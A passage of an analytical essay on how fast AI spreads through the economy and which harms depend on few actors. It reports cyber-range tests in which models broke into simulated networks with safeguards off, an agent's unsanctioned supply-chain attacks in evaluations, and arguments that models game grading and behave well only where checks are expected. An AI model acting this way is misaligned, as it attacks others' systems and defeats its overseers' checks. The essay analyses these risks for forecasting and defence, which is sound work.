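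This survey also provides evidence on whether slow adoption reflects friction or missing capability. Standard predictions based on job tasks imply that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8 percent do. They handle sensitive records, and privacy rules and the consequences of errors are plausible reasons for the gap. Special education teachers and office machine repairers use AI about twice as much as predicted. Workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users in similar jobs. If this is because people learn by experience, use will keep deepening for some time even if models don't improve. However, people who like AI may simply have started earlier.

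Spending is far more uneven than these averages show. In Ramp's data, the median business that pays for AI spends \$12 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1 percent spends \$7,401, or nearly \$89,000 a year, which is as much as many salaries. Fortune (2026) reports that the top 1 percent account for about 80 percent of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses. AI revenue can therefore change a great deal when a few hundred companies change their habits, even if the typical firm uses AI no differently.

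Those companies don't always buy the best model. The share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September, according to Fortune, and the average price businesses paid for a million tokens had fallen 41 percent since March. Many customers seem to have decided that a cheaper model is good enough. For a diffusion forecast, the best released model can therefore be a poor guide to what businesses use, even when they use AI heavily.

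### Compared with the PC and the internet

Generative AI has gained users much faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Economists usually count from the first mass-market product, which for generative AI was ChatGPT in November 2022. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that the internet reached 20 percent of American adults after two years and the PC after three. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, 45 percent of working-age adults used generative AI, a figure first published as nearly 40 percent. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) updated the share to 54.6 percent, and it was 62 percent in May 2026.

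Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that workers took up generative AI faster than the PC, and that the gap was wider when home use was included. In late 2024, 27 percent of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and 10 percent had used it every workday. By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used it for their jobs at least sometimes.

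AI spread this fast partly because a chatbot runs on the PCs and internet connections that people already have. The comparison also counts users rather than hours, as Narayanan and Kapoor objected. Growth in hours looks slower. The share of work hours spent using AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in about a year and a half. If it followed the same logistic curve as hybrid corn, with a ceiling of 100 percent, it would reach 50 percent in roughly another nine years. I wouldn't put much weight on that date, because it rests on two points near the bottom of the curve and nobody knows the ceiling. But it does show that a technology can gain users at a record pace and still be a decade from doing or assisting half of the work.

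### Large firms, small firms and different industries

AI use is highest in large firms. In the Census data that Willison charted, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, up from around 30 percent in February. The figure was 33.5 percent for firms with 100 to 249 employees and between 21 and 24 percent for each size group below 50 employees. Firms with one to four employees had slightly higher use than those with five to nineteen, perhaps because an owner who does everything can start using a chatbot without needing approval.

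The share of workers whose employer uses AI is much higher than the share of firms that use it, because large firms employ so many people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. The worker share doesn't measure how deeply firms use AI, since a company with 10,000 employees adds all of them to the total even if only its marketing department uses it.

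AI use varies more by industry than by firm size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports early May rates of 39.7 percent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance. The national rate was 19.8 percent, and the retail rate was about 14 percent. Ramp (2025) reports much higher rates, but the same industries lead. Its November 2025 rates were 74 percent in technology, 60 percent in finance and 36 percent in retail.

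The two sources differ on health care. In the Census data, AI use in health care and social assistance rose from 18.1 percent in November 2025 to 27.6 percent in the autumn of 2026, moving further above the national average. In Ramp's data, health care ranks below manufacturing and retail. This may be because clinics use AI features built into software they already had, which Ramp can't identify as AI spending, or because the retailers that use Ramp aren't typical.

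Above-average adoption in health care is compatible with the argument that AI spreads slowest where mistakes do the most harm, because a clinic can adopt AI quickly for paperwork and still keep it away from decisions about treatment. The Census Bureau counts a clinic as using AI even if it only uses it to write a newsletter. Use is much lower close to the patient. Only 10.4 percent of licensed practical and vocational nurses use generative AI at work, and workers use it for prescribing treatment far less than predictions based on task content suggest.

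### Factories, robots and driverless cars

Most of these surveys measure AI used on a screen. Physical work is a harder test because the AI has to control a machine or at least help someone who does. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* uses national Census data to show that agriculture, transportation and construction have low rates of AI use, and that manufacturing is in the lower half of American industries. Among the surveyed executives' firms, 9 percent used robotics and 3 percent used autonomous vehicles. The 9 percent may overstate AI's role, since some respondents may have counted conventional industrial robots, which repeat fixed movements.

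Some firms used AI well before chatbots. Yotzov and colleagues cite two studies, one by McElheran and co-authors and one by Acemoglu and co-authors, which estimate from a 2019 government survey that 3 percent of American firms and 13 percent of workers across all industries used AI. These figures suggest that early use was concentrated in larger companies, which could afford the data and specialists that older systems needed.

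Factory workers are using generative AI more. In the Real-Time Population Survey's series for production occupations, the share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 1.9 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 4.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 6.3 percent for all workers (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*). The series is noisy. Within three quarters it rose to 5.7 percent, fell to 3.7 and returned to 5.7, which more likely reflects a small sample than factories dropping AI and then bringing it back. Averages over several quarters are more reliable, and they rose from 2.7 percent over the first three quarters to 4.9 percent over the last four.

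Most of this use is probably in the paperwork around production. No workers reported using AI to drive trucks, collect specimens from patients or prepare treatment areas. But 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers and 75.7 percent of people who repair computers and office machines used it for some part of their job. These jobs also involve looking things up, planning and writing to customers. Asking a chatbot to explain an error code saves a machine operator some time, but it doesn't make the machine run faster.

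AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, are still little used in production. In McKinsey's survey, 12 percent of respondents said their organizations were scaling up agents in IT, the highest share for any business function. Manufacturing had the lowest, at 3 percent.

The way firms pay for AI helps explain why offices are ahead of factories. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 senior finance executives at American companies for *AI, productivity, and work*. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65 percent of AI spending at smaller firms and 54 percent at large ones, with the rest going to things like hardware and software built in-house. An office can rent AI by the month and cancel it, but a factory that uses AI to control its machines has to buy equipment, stop the line to install it and retrain people, much as manufacturers did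 when they rebuilt their plants around electric motors. The early dip of the productivity J-curve is therefore more likely in factories than in firms that have only bought subscriptions.

Driverless cars show how safety rules can slow the adoption of a capability. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in some American cities, after more than two decades of development, but very few firms use autonomous vehicles of any kind. Unlike a chatbot supplier, a driverless car operator needs regulators' permission to run its service on public roads, usually one state or city at a time, and can lose that permission after a serious accident.

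Some of that delay reflects limits in capability rather than friction. Regulators hold back partly because a system that drives well on most days can still fail in rare situations, such as an unusual road closure. Developers need to drive many miles on real roads to find those situations, and the rules limit how quickly they can do so. Capability and permission therefore have to advance together. A forecaster will calculate a much longer diffusion lag by dating the capability from the first successful driverless trip than from the point when the cars can handle nearly everything.

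### Effects on productivity, jobs and profits

Most firms report that AI has changed very little. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89 percent of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90 percent said it had not affected employment. On average, AI had raised productivity by 0.29 percent and left employment unchanged. Census answers from the same winter are similar. Tabarrok reports that 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their total employment in the past six months, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and 95.7 percent reported no change.

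These answers don't rule out a loss of white-collar jobs through weaker hiring, because a firm that decides not to replace people who leave may not think of this as an effect of AI. British firms that expect AI to reduce their workforce said about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

Executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expect a productivity gain of about 2.3 percent. Even so, executives at 60 percent of all firms expect no effect on productivity. By contrast, American employees who answered the same questions predicted that AI would increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

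The survey's method limits how large an effect it can find. Executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted the highest, an increase of more than 5 percent, as a gain of 7.5 percent. Even a firm that expected to double its productivity would count as 7.5 percent. This makes little difference while most firms report no change, but if AI began to transform a minority of firms, the average would greatly understate the effect.

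Baslandze and colleagues get higher numbers by asking executives how much AI changed revenue and employment, then calculating productivity from the answers. The result is a gain of about 0.6 percent in 2025 and an expected 1.8 percent in 2026, with more than 2 percent in finance and highly skilled services. The executives' direct estimates of their productivity gains were higher still. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that benefits that haven't yet reached revenue could explain the difference, but the executives may also have been optimistic about a purchase they had approved. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026, mostly at large companies.

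McKinsey's survey results give some reason to discount expectations about jobs in particular. The share of respondents who expected in 2025 that AI would shrink their workforce over the following year was about double the share who reported a year later that it had.

McKinsey's *Four perspectives on what matters now in AI* reports that 80 percent of respondents say AI has improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent say it has contributed to their organization's earnings. The share reporting an effect on earnings is about the same as a year earlier, even though models improved and use grew. These answers about earnings are opinions, because respondents can't observe what their company would have earned without AI.

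The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* reports that coding tools have more than tripled the amount of code developers write, but the amount of software they release has grown by only 30 percent because people still have to check, test and launch it. By Amdahl's law, a threefold speedup in writing code would produce a 1.3-fold speedup overall if writing code were about 35 percent of the original work. The real share could be higher, since some of the extra code may be longer without doing more. The research, which a technology company commissioned, also found that only a quarter of organizations had changed how they work to make use of AI.

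National statistics don't yet clearly show an effect from AI. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reported in mid-November that AI wasn't visible in overall American productivity numbers. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at large listed companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Executives told Peck that workflows needed redesigning and that some companies, including banks, had halted projects because they might be liable for an AI agent's mistakes.

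This absence is what the figures on hours would lead us to expect. Reported time savings rose by 0.6 percentage points in about a year and a half. If workers had turned every saved minute into extra output, annual productivity growth would have been about 0.4 percentage points higher. An increase of that size is worth a lot of money, but it would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth over so short a period. Flat statistics are therefore good evidence against a large economy-wide effect before late 2026, but they provide almost no evidence on whether there was a small one.

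### Use that these figures miss

The share of work hours spent using AI leaves out work that AI does unattended. Bick and colleagues ask how long people spent actively using AI, so they don't count the hours an agent works overnight. Complete automation can even lower the measured share. If a driverless truck replaces a driver, nobody remains in that job to answer the survey. As agents do more work unattended, hours of use will become a worse measure of depth, and businesses' spending or use of computing power may become better measures.

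Another gap, which Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge, is that their surveys of existing firms don't capture effects at firms yet to open. If AI spreads mainly through startups that are built around it and take customers from older competitors, executives at the older firms could truthfully report that AI had little effect on their own business until they began losing sales.

National surveys provide almost no information about AI companies' use of their own models. Baslandze and colleagues deliberately focus on typical firms rather than AI producers. Ramp counts payments to suppliers, and a developer doesn't pay itself to use its own model. Suppose 50,000 Americans worked at frontier AI companies and used AI in every hour of their work. Among roughly 160 million employed people, they would add 0.03 percentage points to the national share of work hours that involve AI. A survey of 14,000 workers,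 about as many as Bick and colleagues reached over a year, would include four or five of them.

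## Which dangers need only a few capable users or one developer?

Adoption surveys don't cover attackers or AI companies' use of their own models. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, describe two routes to harm: more capable AI lowers the barriers to high-risk activities, and wider adoption brings risks into everyday work. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of control over an AI system inside the company that built it arise mainly through the first route, so any of them could happen while most firms barely use AI.

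### Splitting the delay

Even a harm that needs only one actor doesn't follow immediately from a new capability. An attacker first has to get hold of it, which takes an access time $T_A$. Building an operation around it, with people, targets and a way to profit, takes a further $T_B$. Meanwhile, defenders learn of the danger and fix their weaknesses. If they finish at $T_D$, counted from when the capability first existed, then the period in which an attack can succeed is

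$$\text{exposure} = \max\bigl(0,\; T_D - (T_A + T_B)\bigr)$$

Suppose that after a capability first appears, attackers need five months to get it and two more to use it, while defenders need twelve months to prepare. That leaves five months of exposure. If attackers get the capability in three months, the exposure grows to seven months. If they still need five months but defenders prepare within seven, there is no exposure.

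Defenders fix a weakness at different times, and an attacker can pick the slowest. If 95 percent of 1,000 hospitals fixed a weakness in time, 50 would still have it.

The number of people with access matters even when one person is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose each person has an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing one per year. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 2 percent with 20 people and 63 percent with 1,000. A forecaster therefore needs to know who can get the capability and what could stop them.

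### Britain's network tests, April to December 2026

Cyberattacks are the best test case for the delay between AI capability and real-world use because there is evidence about both. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures what models can do in simulated computer networks called cyber ranges, and other agencies receive reports of real attacks.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes. A newer version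 of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a range that simulates an industrial control system, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI had left a route through The Last Ones for the models to find. For its next major test, Zero Energy, it spent five months building a hardened company network with no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models broke in during every completed run, without human help.

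| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

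Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost \$168, compared with 42.6 hours and \$429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also saw the models form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

Several conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in public use. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching for intruders. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to navigate.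 AISI considers the result a minimum estimate of the models' abilities.

These tests are strong evidence that frontier models can move through a well-built network on their own once they have a foothold. They are much weaker evidence that the models can break in from outside, and no evidence that they can evade an alert security team. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found limits. The model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category.

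AI cyber capabilities have repeatedly improved faster than AISI projected. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

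### How soon outsiders get the same ability

The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. A developer that releases an open-weight model loses most of these powers, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The time lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is therefore a useful estimate of how long an attacker with no special connections must wait to use a new capability without these controls.

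AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On tests of specific skills, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, a cyber range that tests a longer attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it tested the models on few ranges. Money was no obstacle, since a long run on the range cost an estimated \$46 with GLM-5.2 and about \$85 with either Claude model.

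Estimates based on general ability have moved the same way. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Then in July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, whose weights it planned to release later that month. The newsletter Interconnects judged that the gap, previously put at a disputed 6 to 9 months, had shrunk to perhaps 3 to 5. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by December 3, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

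The 93-day figure is the time an open model took to match a proprietary model's earlier score on one index, but the size of the gap depends on the test. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points below the leading closed models on another index. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 percent.

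Kimi K3.1 Pro may also be less useful to an attacker than its general ability suggests. Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this disclosure unusually frank for a model launch. AISI warns that people with access to a model's weights can often undo training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It is less clear whether they could as easily restore a skill that a developer has weakened, and other developers may not weaken their models' exploit-writing at all.

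Three to seven months is therefore a reasonable range for the access time in 2026, with the upper half more likely for hacking. But that range may not hold for the latest models. AISI cautioned that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some attackers don't have to wait for an open model, because they can buy illegally resold access to closed ones.

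### Real attacks since September

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used automated frameworks originally designed to test a client's defenses. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to these frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to closed models.

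Figures from Japan support the same conclusion. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than 7 a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many. A single break-in at a shared supplier could also lead dozens of its customers to file reports, so the number of separate attacks may have grown less than the number of reports.

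The estimated lag between capability and attacks depends on which models the attackers used. If they bought resold access to the strongest closed models, the lag was about five months, counting from April, when a model first completed The Last Ones, to the rise in attacks in September. If they used open models, the count starts earlier, because GLM-5.2 offered outsiders in June roughly what Claude models had offered between November and February. The total lag would then be seven to ten months, with four to seven for access and about three for building operations.

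The lag of five to ten months is a rough estimate. Nobody has shown that the models AISI tested, or open models of similar ability, caused the rise. Attackers with skills of their own don't need a model that can complete a whole attack alone, so the relevant capability may have existed earlier. Agencies may also have become better at recognizing AI's involvement. But even a lag twice as long would be far shorter than the decades electricity took to raise factory output.

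If the same lag applied to the ability demonstrated on Zero Energy, criminals would have it between about February and July 2027. This estimate counts from September 2026, when AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra. Criminals might get the ability later if safeguards on closed models hold and the makers of open models follow Moonshot's example.

### The attacks were not new

The NCSC's findings also contain the best evidence against alarm. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and the tools their AI agents used gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agency believes good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

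Three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both this and the November 24 report could be true if attackers were mostly using old flaws more often. But the officials' statement does mean that original research like the Astra models' work on Zero Energy was not yet visible in real attacks.

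This lends some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose 2025 essay argued that defenses against misuse belong mainly downstream of the model, where people can see the context. A model can't easily distinguish a marketer from a fraudster when asked to write a persuasive email, but an email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all AI-assisted attacks, an organization can protect itself without controlling the models.

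But organizations had known about these precautions for years, and the attacks succeeded against those that hadn't taken them. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, attributed the growing danger to vulnerabilities that people had "tolerated for far too long". When attackers have time to try only a few organizations, a weakness in any one of them is less likely to be exploited. When AI lets attackers check every organization with little effort, neglect that used to be survivable becomes dangerous, even though the method of attack is the same.

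Forecasters could have anticipated the autumn's events better by tracking the price and ability of the models that attackers could get, along with the number of organizations that had left old weaknesses unfixed. Those who watched only the best closed models would have expected trouble in April, several months too soon, while those who watched business adoption would have had no warning.

### When defenders are the slow adopters

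Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion to give society time to adapt. It does when the harm would come from the slow adopters, such as hospitals that might rely on a faulty diagnostic tool. But slow diffusion leaves society less protected when defenders are slow to adopt. For example, the procurement rules that delay a hospital's purchase of a chatbot also delay its purchase of new security software.

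Defenders, however, can use the strongest closed models before criminals have anything comparable. OpenAI gives approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions, and AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Defenders are using some of that time well. Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

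A few large suppliers can write fixes quickly with AI's help, but thousands of organizations then have to install them, often on old equipment that they can't easily switch off. Because AI has sped up the step that a few capable suppliers already handled, Amdahl's law implies that installation now accounts for most of the delay. Meanwhile, the gap between frontier and open-weight models has fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7, which cuts the time defenders have to prepare by about a third.

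The move to post-quantum cryptography is a more extreme case. Much of the encryption that protects banking, government records and private messages depends on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Replacements exist, but organizations have to find every place where they use the old methods, including inside equipment they bought years ago, and then change it without breaking communication with everyone else. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether there is enough time. Let $x$ be the number of years for which information must stay secret, $y$ the years needed to switch to new encryption, and $z$ the years until someone can break the old kind. There is a problem if

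$$x + y > z$$

The secrecy period matters because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them later. Suppose medical records must stay private for 10 years, the switch to new encryption takes 8 years, and the old encryption fails in 12. A record that a hospital sends just before it finishes the switch should stay secret until year 18 but becomes readable in year 12. Nobody would notice a problem for more than a decade, and by then it would be too late to protect the recorded messages.

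The American standards agency, NIST, published its main post-quantum standards in August 2024. In guidance issued in 2025, the NCSC gave British organizations until 2028 to identify the changes they needed, until 2031 to make the most urgent ones and until 2035, eleven years after NIST published the standards, to finish. The easy parts went much faster because a few browser makers and network companies could switch on post-quantum encryption for everyone. By October 2025 more than half of the human web traffic handled by the internet company Cloudflare already used it, according to the company's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025*.

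AI can shorten $z$, the time until encryption can be broken, much more easily than $y$, the time needed to replace it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results from an internal Claude model that included a new quantum attack on some problems related to post-quantum encryption. The attack doesn't break the new American standards, and *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) advised organizations to continue switching to post-quantum encryption. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that in the same week, separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use led American officials to urge a faster switch, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A mathematical discovery can bring the deadline forward overnight, while hospitals and other organizations still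 need time to replace their equipment. Slow diffusion of the new encryption therefore increases the risk, so a forecaster who assumed that slow diffusion always postpones harm would be wrong here.

### Does AI help novices do dangerous biology?

A biological attack could in principle kill far more people than most cyberattacks, and it too would need only a small group. But it takes much longer to prepare because the work is physical. The main question for forecasters is whether AI lets untrained people do what only experts could do before.

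Language models appear to help people with written tasks relevant to biosecurity. When Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet, according to the model's 2025 system card, the safety document published at its release. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on computer-based biology problems relevant to security. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

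In laboratory work, by contrast, a randomized trial found no statistically significant benefit from language models. The research organization Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025, with 153 novices attempting a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2 percent of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. That is about four people and five people, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

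The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. The researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial also doesn't show what current models can do. They are more than a year newer, so the null result may not hold for them.

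The contrast between written and practical tests is another example of the construct validity problem. Someone with a plan that impresses graders still needs hands-on skill, materials and time to make a weapon. These obstacles give governments more opportunities to intervene than they have with hacking. For example, governments can require companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders and customers. But defenders are slow here too, because a new vaccine has to go through trials and then reach millions of people, whereas a software company can fix a flaw in days.

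Forecasters also can't assume that open-weight models lag closed ones by the same amount in biology as in hacking, because AISI explicitly limits its estimate of the gap to cyber capabilities. If the gap in biology is similar, though, any large improvement in what closed models can do for a novice would reach open-weight models within months, and developers could neither control who used it nor recall it.

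### Loss of control inside one company

A developer has immediate access to its newest model and itself supplies the code, computing power and tools the model uses for internal work. If the model pursued goals its developers didn't intend, the outcome would depend on whether they noticed and could stop it.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) summarizes the reasoning. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. A model that has learned to get high scores this way could behave well wherever it predicts a check and badly elsewhere. This argument doesn't require businesses or the public to adopt AI first. If automating research brings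 more capable models sooner, developers would also have less time to find such behavior in each one.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to warnings of this kind by pointing to safeguards outside the model. A company can restrict what a model can access, monitor its actions, keep audit records and build in automatic shutoffs, much as it protects itself against faulty software or a dishonest employee. They also argue that a system has to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so dangerous tendencies should appear early.

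The safeguards they list are useful, but the argument about earning trust gradually is weaker inside an AI company, which can put a new model to work on its own systems within days and without a regulator's approval. The argument also depends on good behavior in minor tasks predicting good behavior in important ones, which Christiano doubts.

AISI's tests are relevant to how strong the outside safeguards need to be. Because of a setup error, the models in the Zero Energy test started inside the network, as a model that a developer uses internally would. This makes the result less informative about outside hackers but more relevant to this question. From inside, two models got through a hardened network every time. However, they had been told to attack it and nobody was monitoring them, whereas a developer can monitor its models and cut them off.

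There is also some evidence of models attacking without permission. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The institute also published a report on an agent's unsanctioned behavior during one of its own routine cyber evaluations. On October 1, it described changes it had made to the security of its test environment and the work that remained. These findings show that safeguards outside the model need continual strengthening as capabilities grow, even at an institution that specializes in testing dangerous models, though they don't show that any model has the goal of taking over.

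Safeguards outside the model could keep it under its developer's control, but only if developers improve them as fast as they improve the models. The risk of escape depends on what the newest internal model can do, which systems its developer lets it access and how closely anyone is watching it. Adoption by other firms has almost no effect on that risk, but it may greatly affect how much damage an escaped model could do. The model would have many more ways to cause harm in a society that has connected AI to its factories, payment systems and weapons than in one that mostly uses AI to draft emails.

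## Which dangers grow with the breadth of use?

Some harms barely exist until many people or institutions rely on AI. To estimate when such a harm will become serious, a forecaster needs to know whether it grows with breadth of use, depth of use or delegated authority, which is permission for AI to decide or act without a person approving each step. National adoption rates are a good guide only to harms that grow with breadth, so they are less useful for forecasting job losses, which depend more on depth.

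### 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. That trend gives about 33.4 million jobs today, while the actual figure is about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers are hiring fewer people rather than laying more off.

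The result depends heavily on the choice of trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Institute's chief economist, had previously counted about 3 million missing jobs using the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9 percent a year. The newer estimate uses a period that includes the 2008–09 recession, so its trend is presumably slower. Over the six years since 2019, a difference of half a percentage point in annual growth adds up to about a million jobs. The two estimates also seem to cover slightly different industries.

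In *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic*, Hobijn and Şahin (2022) argued that an earlier use of this method unrealistically assumed that falling unemployment would keep boosting job growth as it had before the pandemic. Levanon's shorter baseline is especially vulnerable to this criticism.

Irwin and Brown report that the researchers accept higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible rival explanations. Levanon doubts that overhiring by technology companies explains much, because the information sector accounts for only 246,000 of the 3 million missing jobs. Levanon also argues that the gap would be shrinking if the disturbance were temporary, but it is growing. However, a lasting slowdown in job growth would widen the gap every year, whatever its cause.

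The best argument against AI as the original cause of the decline in white-collar employment is that the decline had already begun by September 2023, when fewer than 4 percent of firms used AI. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) also notes that it began long before AI threatened widespread job losses.

AI is a more plausible cause of the recent losses. Workers say AI saves them 2.2 percent of their work hours, which equals the working time of about 3.5 million people. Less than half of that saving could explain the whole shortfall if employers used it to leave posts unfilled. The losses have also sped up. The Straits Times' *Tech, finance sectors in US losing 28,000 jobs monthly show AI impact* (2026) reports that finance and information lost an average of 28,000 jobs a month in 2026, compared with an average of about 17,000 a month for all white-collar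 work since April 2023.

*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US exists to deal with job losses from AI and that its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. RAISE US therefore has an interest in estimates of those losses, although AI companies could benefit from either a high estimate, which makes their products look powerful, or a low one.

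### Fewer openings for young workers

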